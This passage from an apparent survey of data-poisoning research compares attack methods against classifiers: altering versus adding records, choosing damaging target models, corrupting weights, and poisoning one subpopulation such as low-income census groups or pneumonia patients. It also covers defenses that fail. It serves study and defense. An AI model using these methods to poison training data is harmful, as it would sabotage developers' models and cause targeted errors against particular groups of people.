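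The attacker wants the two weights to be equal, which means closing a gap of 5.70. The attack did this by changing four records slightly, while a gradient-based attack stopped after a few iterations. The paper plots the result but doesn't give the size of the changes, the final gap or the accuracy of the poisoned classifier. Making the weights equal is also easier than reaching one particular model, because any classifier with equal weights will do, and it need not be less accurate.

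The same team had earlier tried the method on two other tasks. In *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier that uses GPS data to tell cars from trucks by how much their acceleration and deceleration vary. Training on clean data gave weights of $-11.2$ and $-2.5$, and the goal was again to make them equal. The attack did this by altering six records while keeping every feature within the range of the clean data. The gradient-based attack stopped early because its formula depends on records lying exactly on the margin, and the computed gradient was zero when none did.

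In their other experiment, which is objective-driven, the attacker tries to make the estimated length of a queue at a traffic light as wrong as possible. For each cycle of the light, the victim fits a line to vehicles' arrival times and their travel times through the intersection. Later arrivals wait less, so the line slopes down, and the point where it reaches zero indicates the length of the queue. The slope has to stay within a plausible range, and the altered records have to keep vehicles in order and a minimum time apart.

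The semi-derivative attack flattened the line until the slope reached its limit at the 13th iteration. Up to then, a gradient attack that also chose the most sensitive record did just as well. After that, the gradient attack still made changes meant to tilt the line, which could now only shift sideways, and around the 17th iteration these changes made the estimate more accurate again. The semi-derivative attack kept increasing the error, though more slowly.

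This comparison shows the value of accounting for constraints more than the value of semi-derivatives. Wang and colleagues note that their gradient baselines ignore the inequality constraints. Once training would push the slope past its limit, an ordinary derivative exists again. A gradient attack that held the slope fixed could use that derivative, but they didn't test one.

The queue attack also increased total delay at a simulated intersection whose signals relied on the estimated queues. Delay rose by 8% in medium traffic and 15% in heavy traffic, but did not change in light traffic. Three regression methods designed to resist outliers or poisoned data failed to identify the altered records or correct the estimate.

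### Altering compared with adding

An attacker who alters a record gains twice, because the new value pulls toward the target and the old value no longer pulls away from it. In the earlier example with ten clean points at 0 and allowed values from $-1$ to 1, reaching an average of 0.5 takes ten added points. Changing five of the existing points to 1 does the same. For $n$ clean points at 0 and a target $\theta_p$ between 0 and 1, the attacker needs

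$$\frac{n\,\theta_p}{1-\theta_p}\;\text{ added points, or }\;n\,\theta_p\;\text{ altered ones.}$$

| Target | Added points per 100 clean | Altered points per 100 clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 90 |
| 1 | No number is enough | 100 |

The advantage is therefore small when the attacker needs only a little poison. This fits the earlier test in which Lu and colleagues replaced clean digit images at a ratio of 0.03 instead of adding to them. The gain was small for the neural networks too.

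| Victim | Drop after adding | Drop after replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.97 points | 23.10 points |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 points | 6.35 points |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 points | 9.62 points |

The test's design also made a large difference unlikely. Poison made up about 3% of the training set in both versions, and the removed images were a random sample. The remaining clean images therefore had nearly the same average gradient as the full set.

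Choosing which records to change can matter much more. Suppose five of the ten clean points are at $-1$ and five are at 1, so they still average 0. To raise the average to 0.5, an attacker would have to add ten points at 1. Overwriting randomly chosen points with 1 would take about five changes, but overwriting only points at $-1$ would take three.

The lower bound of Suya and colleagues covers only attackers who add points. For attackers who alter existing data, Lipschitz continuity gives a lower bound on the total change. If the model moves by at most $K$ times the change in the data, then moving it a distance $d$ takes a total change of at least $d/K$. This bound applies to the total change, not the number of records altered, so an attacker with access to many records can change each one slightly. In the ten-point example, raising every record by 0.5 reaches the target without any extreme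 values.

Wang and colleagues suggest that defenders check $K$ and redesign models for which it is very large. In their example, moving one feature value by 1 changes a regression slope from 1,960 to $-206$. However, that model has a negative penalty, which rewards large weights, and they acknowledge that nobody would use such a penalty in practice.

They also adapted their method to add points, to compare it with the greedy attack on the car and truck classifier. The greedy attack equalized the weights with four added points, while the adapted method needed nine. But the adapted method's points started as copies of real records near the margin and stayed close to the clean data. Two standard anomaly detectors, trained on clean data, flagged all of the greedy attack's points and none of the adapted method's. The greedy attack picks the most effective point anywhere in the allowed set, so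 a narrower set would probably make its points harder to detect and increase the number it needs.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) tests a general solver on an attack that changes only the responses in a regression dataset, with a cap on the total change. On five problems with 100 training points each, the solver's attack did significantly more damage than the best of 2,000 random attempts. The attack maximizes validation error and has no target model.

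Whether this attack is a realistic threat depends on which records the attacker can alter. The transport attack searches the whole dataset for the most sensitive records, so it suits someone who has compromised the central database or the channel that feeds it. A driver with one hacked phone can change only their own trips, which may have no effect on the model.

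## Choosing a damaging target model

The target in the transport attack was two equal weights, which need not make a classifier any worse. An attacker who wants errors needs a target model that makes them and that the available poison can at least roughly produce, but these two requirements conflict.

The best target is the most harmful model reachable with the attacker's budget. Every attack's outcome is a reachable model, so this target is the outcome of the best possible attack, and finding it is as hard as solving the original bilevel problem. Attackers therefore rely on heuristics. They train on mislabeled data, refine that method by updating the model as they go, or overwrite a clean model's weights. Nobody has shown that any of these methods finds the best target.

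### Training on mislabeled examples

The label-flipping heuristic of Koh and colleagues takes four steps:

1. Train the clean model $\theta_c$.
2. Select test examples by their loss and flip their labels.
3. Add $r$ copies of each flipped example to the clean data. Call the added set $D_{flip}$.
4. Train on the mixture and keep the result as the target $\theta_p$.

The target has learned wrong answers to test examples, so it should have a high test error. A short argument shows why it may still fit the clean data well. Leaving the penalty aside, $\theta_p$ has the lowest total loss on the mixture, so

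$$L(\theta_p;D_c)+L(\theta_p;D_{flip})\;\le\;L(\theta_c;D_c)+L(\theta_c;D_{flip}).$$

Losses are never negative, so dropping the second term on the left gives

$$L(\theta_p;D_c)\;\le\;L(\theta_c;D_c)+L(\theta_c;D_{flip}).$$

The target's total loss on the clean data therefore exceeds the clean model's by at most the clean model's loss on the flipped examples. The increase is small if there are few flipped examples, or if the clean model already comes close to giving them the wrong labels.

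Choosing which examples to flip involves a trade-off. Under the hinge loss, an example with a margin of $-0.5$ has a loss of 1.5 before flipping and 0.5 after. Each copy raises the limit on the target's clean loss by only 0.5, but flipping the example does little new harm because the clean model already gets it wrong. An example with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0 before flipping and 3 after. Flipping it does more harm, and the inequality allows a larger increase in clean loss. Koh and colleagues select examples with a high loss before flipping in their pseudocode, but examples with a high loss after flipping in their experiments.

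On the Enron emails, they tried nine values of $r$, from 1 to 33, with eleven loss thresholds, which gave 99 candidates. They dropped every candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than some other candidate, which left 48. The same procedure on the larger IMDB dataset left 18. They then ran the KKT attack on each target with seven splits of the poison between the classes, for a total of 336 combinations on Enron.

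For many of these candidates, the flipped set is so large that the inequality's limit on the clean loss is too high to be useful. The thresholds kept between 45% and 95% of the 1,035 test emails, and the flipped sets ranged from about 470 emails to more than 32,000, compared with 4,137 clean ones. The attack instead relies on trying many targets and checking which one works.

If the victim accepts the flipped examples, adding $D_{flip}$ to the clean data produces $\theta_p$ exactly, so label flipping guarantees that the target is reachable at some ratio. But even the smallest flipped set for Enron was almost four times the attacker's budget of 124 emails, so the KKT attack had to reach the target with far fewer examples or only get close to it.

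An attacker can do more damage by aiming for a target that is out of reach than by exactly reaching a modest one. In the earlier regression with limited inputs, the clean slope is 1 and the attacker can add 50 points to the 100 clean ones. Fifty copies of $(1,-2)$ reach a target slope of 0 exactly. An attacker who aims for $-1$ can't reach it, but adds 50 copies of the more extreme point $(1,-3)$ and gets a slope of $-\tfrac13$.

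The heuristic also ignores any filter the victim uses. Koh and colleagues warn that it could therefore fail to produce achievable targets against more sophisticated defenses.

### Updating the model between rounds

Suya and colleagues changed how the heuristic selects examples. In their version of the original method, the attacker always uses the clean model to find high-loss training points to flip. In the adaptive version, the attacker updates the model during the search and uses the updated model to find them. The resulting targets have similar error rates but fit the clean data better.

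They tested both versions on a support vector machine that classifies the digits 1 and 7. The last two columns show how many points the greedy attack needed to bring the loss-based distance to the target down to 0.1.

| Intended error | Target's accuracy, original | Target's accuracy, adaptive | Clean loss, original | Clean loss, adaptive | Poison points, original | Poison points, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
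| 5% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 2,254.6 | 1,767.1 | 2,170 | 1,340 |
| 10% | 88.8% | 88.9% | 4,941.0 | 3,233.1 | 5,810 | 2,432 |
| 15% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 5,428.4 | 4,641.6 | 6,762 | 3,206 |

The 10% row is the fairest comparison, because the two targets are almost equally accurate. The adaptive target has 35% less clean loss and takes 58% fewer poison points. In the other two rows the adaptive target is also slightly less harmful, which may account for part of the saving. (The original targets took 6% to 20% fewer points in the paper's main tests, with the same stopping rule, and Suya and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

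This supports the convergence theorem's implication that targets with a low clean loss are preferable, but clean loss is only a rough guide to how many poison points an attack needs. For the 15% target, clean loss fell by 14% while the number of poison points fell by 53%.

The choice of target can determine whether the attack works. At a poison ratio of 0.29, the greedy attack aimed at the original target with 15% error left the victim 97.3% accurate, close to the clean model's 98.9%. At a ratio of 0.30, the same attack aimed at an adaptive target with 15% error reduced accuracy to 84.3%. A target with high error is therefore useful only if the poison lowers the victim's accuracy as it moves the victim toward that target.

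Suya and colleagues used the adaptive target when comparing the greedy attack with objective-driven attacks. At a poisoning ratio of 0.15, the greedy attack lowered a support vector machine's accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 93.9% for min–max. At a ratio of 0.30, it lowered logistic regression's accuracy to 83.1%, compared with 95.7% for a gradient-based attack.

With the original 15% target, the greedy attack would have done worse than min–max, which reached 92.9% at a ratio of 0.30, so its win depended heavily on the better target. The comparison also used the 2017 version of min–max, which has no target model, rather than the stronger version by Koh and colleagues, which has one. Suya and colleagues leave a systematic search for good targets, including targets for attacks on one group, to future work.

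### Overwriting the weights

Label flipping yields only models that training can produce from mislabeled data. Parameter corruption avoids this restriction by changing the weights directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* to measure how fragile a trained network is. They look for the small change $a$ to the weights that raises the loss the most.

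If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the current weights, a small change raises the loss by about $a^\top g$. When the length of $a$ is fixed at $\rho$, the best choice is to move straight along the gradient:

$$a=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

If the limit applies to each weight separately, every weight moves by $\rho$ in the direction of its own slope. Either way, the attacker needs to compute only one gradient.

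A random change of the same length has far less effect, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With a million weights, a random change typically has about a thousandth of the first-order effect. Sun and colleagues tested a 34-layer ResNet that was 72.5% accurate on ImageNet. Changing every weight by 0.001 along the gradient cut accuracy to 22.2%, while random changes of the same size had no noticeable effect. Changing 100 weights by 1 cut accuracy to 0.1%.

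Their theorem says that the gradient-based change is close to the worst possible one if the loss is convex and smooth and the change is small. Neither condition holds for the neural network targets that Lu and colleagues made this way. They used relative distances of 0.5 and 1, where 1 means a change as long as the clean weight vector. The formula also fails if the gradient is zero, as it is on the training data for a model trained to a perfect minimum without a penalty.

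Lu and colleagues' own results suggest that the method misses models more harmful than those it finds. The table gives the drop in MNIST accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers overwrote the weights.

| Victim | Gradient, distance 0.1 | Random, distance 0.1 | Gradient, distance 0.5 | Gradient, distance 1 | Random, distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.63 | 11.11 | 22.55 | 70.87 | 67.69 |
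| Three-layer network | 0.99 | 15.37 | 20.03 | 66.90 | 65.27 |
| Convolutional network | 0.44 | 27.13 | 24.78 | 86.15 | 79.87 |

At a distance of 0.1, random changes did more harm than gradient-based ones on all three models, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found. On the convolutional network, a random change did more harm than a gradient-based change five times as large. Lu and colleagues don't comment on this or give $\tau$ for the random models, which may be harder to reach.

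Even so, corrupting the weights produces much more harmful models than earlier data poisoning did. With 3% poison, the older TGDA attack moved the logistic regression weights by 2.45 times their own length but lowered accuracy by only 2.79 points. Corruption lowered accuracy by 70.87 points with a change less than half as long.

For their attacks on frozen feature extractors, Lu, Yang and colleagues made the targets by corrupting only the last layer.

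### More harm, higher threshold

A larger change to the weights gives a more harmful target but also a higher $\tau$. A simplified case shows how they are related. Suppose a two-class logistic regression target gets a share $f$ of the clean points wrong and is equally confident about all of them, so every margin is either $m$ or $-m$. Putting these margins into the threshold formula gives

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{m}{0.278}\Big(f-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\Big),\;0\right\}.$$

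The fraction $1/(1+e^m)$ is the error rate that the model's probabilities imply. The threshold is zero until the true error rate exceeds this fraction, then rises in proportion to the excess.

| Error rate on clean data | $\tau$ at $m=1$ | $\tau$ at $m=2$ | $\tau$ at $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 1.30 | 2.72 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 2.73 | 4.88 |

For the two MNIST networks, Lu and colleagues chose targets at a distance of 0.5, which lowered accuracy by 20.03 and 24.78 points. Targets at a distance of 1 would have lowered it by 66.90 and 86.15 points. The modest damage to these networks in their main results is therefore partly due to the cautious choice of target. For logistic regression, they used a distance of 1.

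### Shrinking the target

The table of thresholds also suggests that an attacker could easily improve a target model by keeping its errors and reducing its confidence. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier without a separate intercept does this and lowers $\tau$. The earlier result for logistic regression came from tests Lu and colleagues ran on three MNIST models with Gradient Canceling. Each pair of figures gives the drop in accuracy with the original target and then with the halved one.

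| Victim | $\tau$ | Drop, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | Drop, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Drop, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 → 0.54 | 22.97 → 44.11 | 63.83 → 67.22 | 67.01 → 79.55 |
| Three-layer network | 2.48 → 1.41 | 6.10 → 9.29 | 9.77 → 11.01 | 12.05 → 15.33 |
| Convolutional network | 0.98 → 0.42 | 9.55 → 12.03 | 20.10 → 21.55 | 23.80 → 24.56 |

Halving the weights helped in all nine comparisons. In relative terms, it helped most at 3% poison, where it nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression. It required no change to the attack's search method.

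The three-layer network's result is odd. If Lu and colleagues had halved only its last layer, $\tau$ should have fallen to 1.24 or less, because the loss is convex in that layer's weights. They may have halved the earlier layers too, which can change a network's predictions when its layers have intercepts. An attacker who wants to keep the predictions unchanged can halve just the last layer, including its intercepts.

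Shrinking has a limit, because it leaves less room for error. In a model with one weight, a target of $-1$ still reverses the predictions if training misses it by 0.5, but a target of $-0.1$ fails if training misses it by slightly more than 0.1 in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues tried only a factor of one half in these attacks, so the best amount of shrinking is unknown.

### Reusing another attack's result

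An attacker can also use the model that one attack produces as the target for a second attack. That model is known to be reachable with the amount of poisoned data the first attack used, and the second attack may need less.

Suya and colleagues created target models by flipping labels. Raising the digit classifier's error to roughly 5%, 10% and 15% took 6,510, 8,648 and 10,825 flipped points. When they aimed the greedy attack at the resulting models, it used 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 points, or 73%, 37% and 43% fewer. These reductions are slightly overstated because the greedy attack stopped a little short of each target.

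Lu and colleagues had less success when they aimed Gradient Canceling at the models TGDA had produced. At TGDA's poison ratio of 1, Gradient Canceling lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 4.68 points, compared with TGDA's 4.76, and the three-layer network's by 4.99, compared with 5.49. It did worse on logistic regression, where it needed a ratio of 2.33 to come close to TGDA's result. Gradient Canceling therefore needed at least as much poison as TGDA. Using another attack's model as the target also limits the damage to about what that attack achieved, unless the second attack misses the target in a way that happens to do more harm.

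### Screening the candidates

Lu and colleagues recommend choosing among corrupted models as follows:

1. Make a series of targets at different distances from the clean model.
2. Compute $\tau$ for each and discard those with a $\tau$ above the available poison ratio.
3. Run Gradient Canceling on the rest, with a ratio close to $\tau$, and keep those for which its loss falls below a tenth of its starting value.
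4. Of these, choose the target with the largest drop in validation accuracy.

The second step saves computation, but it can discard the most useful targets. At a ratio of 0.03, it would have ruled out every target in their main experiments, all of which have a listed $\tau$ of about 1 or more. Yet with 3% poison, those targets lowered the victims' accuracy by between 6 and 23 points. The third step is looser than it seems because the loss is half the squared length of the gradient, so a target can pass with almost a third of the original gradient uncanceled.

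Koh and colleagues attack with every candidate target and keep the result with the highest test loss, a rule that better suits an attacker with a small budget. It accounts for attacks that miss their target but still do harm. It requires one attack and one training run per candidate, which takes little compute for a linear model but a lot for a deep network.

### Letting the target move

An attacker who chooses the target model first commits to it before knowing how well the poison can produce it. Some newer attacks avoid this by working out the damage and the poison together.

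In the objective-driven attack from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, the damaging target model changes at every step. Each target is a model that training has just produced, so the attacker always aims at a model that training can reach.

The hard part is tracing each poison pixel's effect back through thousands of training steps. The calculation needs the model's state at every step, and storing all of those states would take too much memory. Engstrom and colleagues save a few states and recompute the others by rerunning parts of training. For 1,000 steps, one setting of their method keeps roughly 30 states in memory and takes about as much computation as four training runs.

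On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues replaced 1,000 of 40,000 training images and cut accuracy from 92% to 78%. Gradient Canceling, aimed at a corrupted model with the same budget, lowered accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues reported much larger drops for Gradient Canceling, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that poison images have valid pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues' attack could also adjust the labels, which Lu and colleagues' version of Gradient Canceling leaves unchanged.

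They had modified the victim's training to make these gradients useful, which a real attacker can't do. When they inserted the same poison into an ordinary training run, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, still a much larger drop than Gradient Canceling achieved.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, use a target gradient instead of a target model. In a gradient attack, an attacker tampers directly with the updates that training applies to a model. Their method constructs data points that produce the same harmful gradients. With as little as 1% of the data poisoned, they reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing. They describe this as a worst-case scenario, so the result is better evidence of what poisoned data can do in principle than of what an attacker with ordinary access could do.

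## Attacks on one subpopulation

A developer who checks a model's overall accuracy will probably notice an indiscriminate attack, but may miss one that harms a small group. If the group makes up a share $\beta$ of the test data, then

$$\text{overall drop}=\beta\times\text{drop in the group}+(1-\beta)\times\text{drop elsewhere}.$$

If an attack doesn't lower accuracy outside the target group, overall accuracy can't fall by more than $\beta$, even if the model gets every member of the group wrong. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) illustrates this with a model that identifies vehicles by sound. Trucks made up about 3% of the training data. Relabeling 48 of them, about a sixth, as "car" made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper presents $\beta$ as a limit for any attack method, but the limit holds only if accuracy outside the group doesn't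 fall.

Some attackers also have a reason to harm or influence one particular group. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, consider an attacker who wants a hospital's software to miss pneumonia in certain patients. The researchers changed "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" for one sex or age group at a time in a set of 26,684 chest X-rays. The trained models missed more pneumonia in the chosen group, and most of these biases carried over to X-rays from two other collections. *Spattack* (2025) covers recommender systems that users' own devices train jointly. When 0.1% of users were malicious, the attack got a chosen item recommended to every user in the target group and affected other users much less.

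A subpopulation attack harms a group that already exists. Unlike in a targeted attack, the attacker doesn't need to know which individuals the model will see. The attacker also doesn't need to alter their data when the model is in use, as a backdoor attack requires. A backdoored model makes mistakes only on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes these inputs as an artificial subpopulation that the attacker creates.

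### A target model that fails on one group

In a model-targeted attack, the target model expresses the attacker's goal. It should have an error rate of at least $r$ on the group and otherwise fit the clean data as well as possible:

$$\theta_p=\arg\min_\theta\;L(\theta;D_c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{error on the group}\ge r.$$

In practice, attackers approximate this with the label-flipping heuristic, keeping a candidate with a low clean loss.

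How well the target model can fit everyone else depends on where the attacked group lies. Suppose a classifier uses one feature, $x$, and there are ten people at each whole number from 1 to 10. Those at 1 to 5 are negative and the rest are positive, so a cutoff at 5.5 classifies everyone correctly. To misclassify the ten people at $x=5$, the attacker can aim for a cutoff of 4.5, which misclassifies nobody else. To misclassify the ten people at $x=1$, the cutoff has to fall below 1, which also misclassifies the 40 people at 2 to 5. Reversing the direction of the classifier would misclassify even more people. The two groups are the same size and the clean model classifies both perfectly, but the second target has a much higher loss on the clean data.

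An attacker who chooses a poor target model wastes poison on unnecessary errors. In one example, Rose and colleagues ran the greedy attack twice against the same group, using two target models that both misclassified the whole group. To make the victim misclassify half the group, the attack needed 87 poison points with the target that had the lower loss on clean data, and 647 with the other.

### Flipping labels within a group

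Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks on one subpopulation in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, without using target models. They measure success by target damage, which is the increase in the error rate on the subpopulation, and collateral damage, which is the increase on everyone else. They measure both on test examples the attacker has never seen, so the attack has to generalize to new members of the subpopulation.

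Their attacker is weaker than the one in most model-targeted work, because they can't see the training data. They have a separate dataset from the same source, which they use to define a group in one of two ways:

- FeatureMatch selects everyone with certain recorded characteristics, such as a combination of race, sex and education.
- ClusterMatch trains a neural network on the attacker's own data, takes the features from one of its layers, and groups similar examples with k-means clustering.

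The attacker then takes examples of the group from their own dataset, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the victim's training data. The table shows ClusterMatch's results when there were as many poison points as training examples in the group. Each figure is an average, in percentage points, over the five groups with the most target damage.

| Dataset and model | Target damage | Collateral damage |
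|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small convolutional network | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, all layers of a large network | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace portraits, last layer only | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace portraits, all layers | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB reviews, last layers only | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB reviews, all layers | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Adult census records, small network | 34.3 | 1.4 |

These attacks use few poison points compared with the size of the whole dataset. The most damaging one on CIFAR-10 used 126, while the victim had 25,000 clean images. But the damage shown in the table is greater than an attacker could expect for a typical group, because Jagielski and colleagues picked the five worst-hit groups, often out of about 100, after measuring the damage. Some groups had few test examples, so chance alone would make a few of them look especially vulnerable.

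Groups from ClusterMatch were usually easier to attack than those from FeatureMatch, which defines groups by recorded characteristics. With twice as many poison points as clean members, the average damage to the five worst groups on Adult was 36.7 points for ClusterMatch and 19.5 for FeatureMatch. Groups defined by characteristics may still be closer to what a real attacker wants. The model's accuracy on one such group, Black women who had finished high school, fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

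Optimizing the poison images after flipping their labels helped only against small models. On ten groups of portraits, an influence-based attack raised the average damage from 8.4 to 38.6 points when training updated only the victim model's last layer, but each attack took 5.4 hours. A faster approximation took 40 seconds and raised the damage to 15.5 points. When training updated every layer, the approximation did worse than plain label flipping.

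An attacker inside the victim's system can change labels during training instead of adding data. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes malicious code that uses a small detector to recognize members of the targeted group, such as green cars, and relabels them as birds when the training software loads them.

### Why large models can be more vulnerable

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some models have no defense against these attacks. Suppose the data consist of $k$ separate subpopulations, and the model gives each subpopulation its most common training label. With $n$ training examples, the smallest subpopulation has at most $n/k$ of them, so an attacker can change its label by adding more than $n/k$ examples with the opposite label. If 50,000 examples fall into 1,000 subpopulations, 51 poison points are always enough.

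Nearest-neighbor classifiers behave roughly like this. Large neural networks may too, because they have enough parameters to memorize small groups separately. Jagielski and colleagues caution that real models don't follow the theorem exactly. Even when a group had twice as much poison as clean data, its accuracy never fell to zero.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) used 1,626 poisoning runs to test whether larger models are more vulnerable. They flipped labels that were already in the training data. In their strongest attack on all three datasets, two-thirds of the targeted group's examples had the wrong label. Target damage was 89% higher for the largest models than for the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on online comments and 22% higher on celebrity portraits.

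The difference was greatest for some medium-sized groups. On one group, 314 nontoxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, the attack lowered the smallest language model's accuracy by 2 points and a larger model's by 82. Model size hardly mattered for the largest groups, because the flipped labels were a substantial part of the whole dataset. The trend has many exceptions. After poisoning, the largest language model was at least as accurate as the smallest on 11 of the 32 groups.

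### Three low-income groups in census data

A linear classifier has one decision boundary for everybody, so it can't simply memorize a wrong answer for one group. Suya and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines and logistic regression models trained on the Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. After balancing the two income classes, they had 15,682 training examples and 7,692 test examples, with 57 features each.

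They divided the data into 20 clusters and kept only the low-income people from each. They chose three of these groups that the clean model classified perfectly, although its accuracy on the whole test set was 78.5% for the support vector machine and 79.9% for logistic regression. For each of the three, they used the label-flipping heuristic to make a target model that labeled every member as high-income.

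As in the tests on digits and dogs, the KKT attack got as many poisoning points as the greedy attack had used. The victim's accuracy on the group started at 100%. The table shows its accuracy after 60% of the points and after all of them.

| Model and group | Poison points | KKT, 60% of points | Greedy, 60% of points | KKT, all points | Greedy, all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, cluster 0 | 1,866 | 14.9% | 35.6% | 15.4% | 0.5% |
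| SVM, cluster 1 | 2,097 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| SVM, cluster 2 | 2,163 | 34.3% | 12.1% | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| Logistic, cluster 0 | 2,005 | 46.7% | 15.9% | 24.3% | 0.4% |
| Logistic, cluster 1 | 1,630 | 96.7% | 34.1% | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| Logistic, cluster 2 | 2,428 | 89.8% | 5.8% | 60.2% | 0.6% |

With its full budget of poisoning points, the greedy attack made the victim misclassify almost everyone in the targeted subpopulation in all six cases. The KKT attack barely affected the logistic regression model on cluster 1. It came closer to the greedy attack on the support vector machine, and on cluster 0 it was ahead at 60% of the budget.

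The attacks took between 1,630 and 2,428 poison points, a poison ratio of 0.10 to 0.15. That is two to three times the size of an average cluster, which has 784 training examples, including the high-income ones. An attacker would need much less poison against a model that decided by majority vote within each cluster.

The lower bounds showed that exactly reproducing the support vector machine's target models would have taken nearly as many points with any attack, but an attacker who only wants errors can use fewer. On cluster 2, the first 433 points of the greedy attack, a ratio of under 0.03, had already cut the support vector machine's accuracy to 24.3%. In another test, Suya and colleagues chose target models that fit the group's true labels especially poorly but still had fairly low loss on the clean data overall. The greedy attack then reached 0% accuracy on each group with 1,179 to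 1,649 points.

Random label flipping with the same number of points did surprisingly well in that test, leaving accuracy between 2.8% and 31.4%, depending on the group and the model. Suya and colleagues suggest that mislabeled members strongly affect their own group because they resemble one another. The greedy attack also could do little to improve on real examples, because 53 of the 57 features are binary.

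These accuracies cover only the attacked groups. Without figures for everyone else, the experiment can't show how easily a developer would notice such an attack.

### Why some groups are harder to attack

Rose and colleagues measured how much the difficulty of an attack varies between groups. They defined difficulty as the smallest poison ratio that makes a linear support vector machine misclassify at least half the group. Earlier trials had required the model to misclassify the whole group, but a few outliers then often determined the result.

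They began with 1,430 synthetic two-feature datasets, which varied in how far apart the two classes were and how many labels were random. They split each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the negative examples in each cluster. On Adult, they formed 4,338 groups of low-income people who shared up to three characteristics, such as occupation and sex. They then set aside every group in which the clean model already misclassified at least half the people.

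When the two classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to attack. Among four example groups from one such dataset, the hardest to attack required a ratio of 0.035. When a line separated the classes well, groups were harder to attack on average, and the difficulty varied much more between groups. Attacks on four example groups from one such dataset required ratios from just over 0.05 to just under 0.36.

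To explain the differences, Rose and colleagues compared difficulty with four properties:

- the gap in clean loss between the clean model and the best target model they had found for the group
- the clean model's accuracy on the group
- the clean model's loss on the group
- the group's size

Only the loss gap was strongly correlated with difficulty, both on the synthetic data and on Adult. The clean model's accuracy and loss indicate how far the group is from the decision boundary, but not which other points are nearby. A group close to the boundary can still be hard to attack if correctly classified points surround it, because moving the boundary past the group misclassifies those points too. In one dataset, two groups were about the same size and the same distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but one took half as much poison to attack as the other.

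The loss gap isn't an independent explanation, because the greedy attack's convergence bound already depends on it. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the choice of attack, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could give different results. Measuring the gap also requires searching for good target models, which is already a large part of preparing an attack.

On Adult, they looked for a property with a more everyday meaning and found one in the share of similar people who have high incomes. For low-income clerical workers, for example, this is the share of all clerical workers who have high incomes. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, attacks were generally easier when this share was higher, but difficulty still varied widely among groups with nearly the same share. Attacking low-income women in clerical jobs took a ratio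 of 0.02 (about 310 points) if their relationship status was "unmarried" and 0.07 (about 1,100 points) if it was "not in family".

Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups were more vulnerable, but they flipped a fixed share of each group's labels, so larger groups received more poison. Rose and colleagues, who measured the poison needed as a share of the whole dataset, found no strong link with size. The studies also used different models, and a linear classifier can't memorize a group the way a large network can. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the smallest groups of comments and portraits fell by only 4 and 9 points on average, apparently because the models didn't apply the wrong label to new members.

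### Defenses that mistake one group for another

Jagielski and colleagues tested several defenses meant to find and remove poison. TRIM trains a model, drops the points with the highest loss and repeats. Sever, which Lu and colleagues also tested, uses gradients instead of losses. In these tests, both defenses were given the exact number of poison points. The table gives target damage, in percentage points, for four groups of portraits with twice as much poison as clean data.

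| Group | No defense | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM almost eliminated the damage to the first group but slightly increased it for the fourth. A small artificial example shows how TRIM can increase the damage. A group has 20 clean points, and the attacker adds 30 with the wrong label. The model learns the majority label, so the clean points have the highest loss and TRIM removes them.

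Two defenses designed against backdoors did no better. On the portraits, activation clustering, which looks for unusual clusters in a network's internal features, detected every poison point but also discarded a quarter of the training data. Target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. On film reviews, the spectral signatures method detected 13.3% of the poison and didn't reduce the damage.

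A related problem is that methods meant to help small honest groups can also strengthen the poison. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied methods that try to improve accuracy on minorities without knowing who belongs to them. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, finds the examples it gets wrong and gives them extra weight when it trains again. On a dataset of bird photographs with 2% poison, it gave extra weight to 94.6% of the rarest honest group and 98.2% of the poison. The model's accuracy on the attacked group fell by 31.4%, relative to a model trained without poison. When the researchers prevented the method from giving the poison extra weight, accuracy fell by 0.8%.

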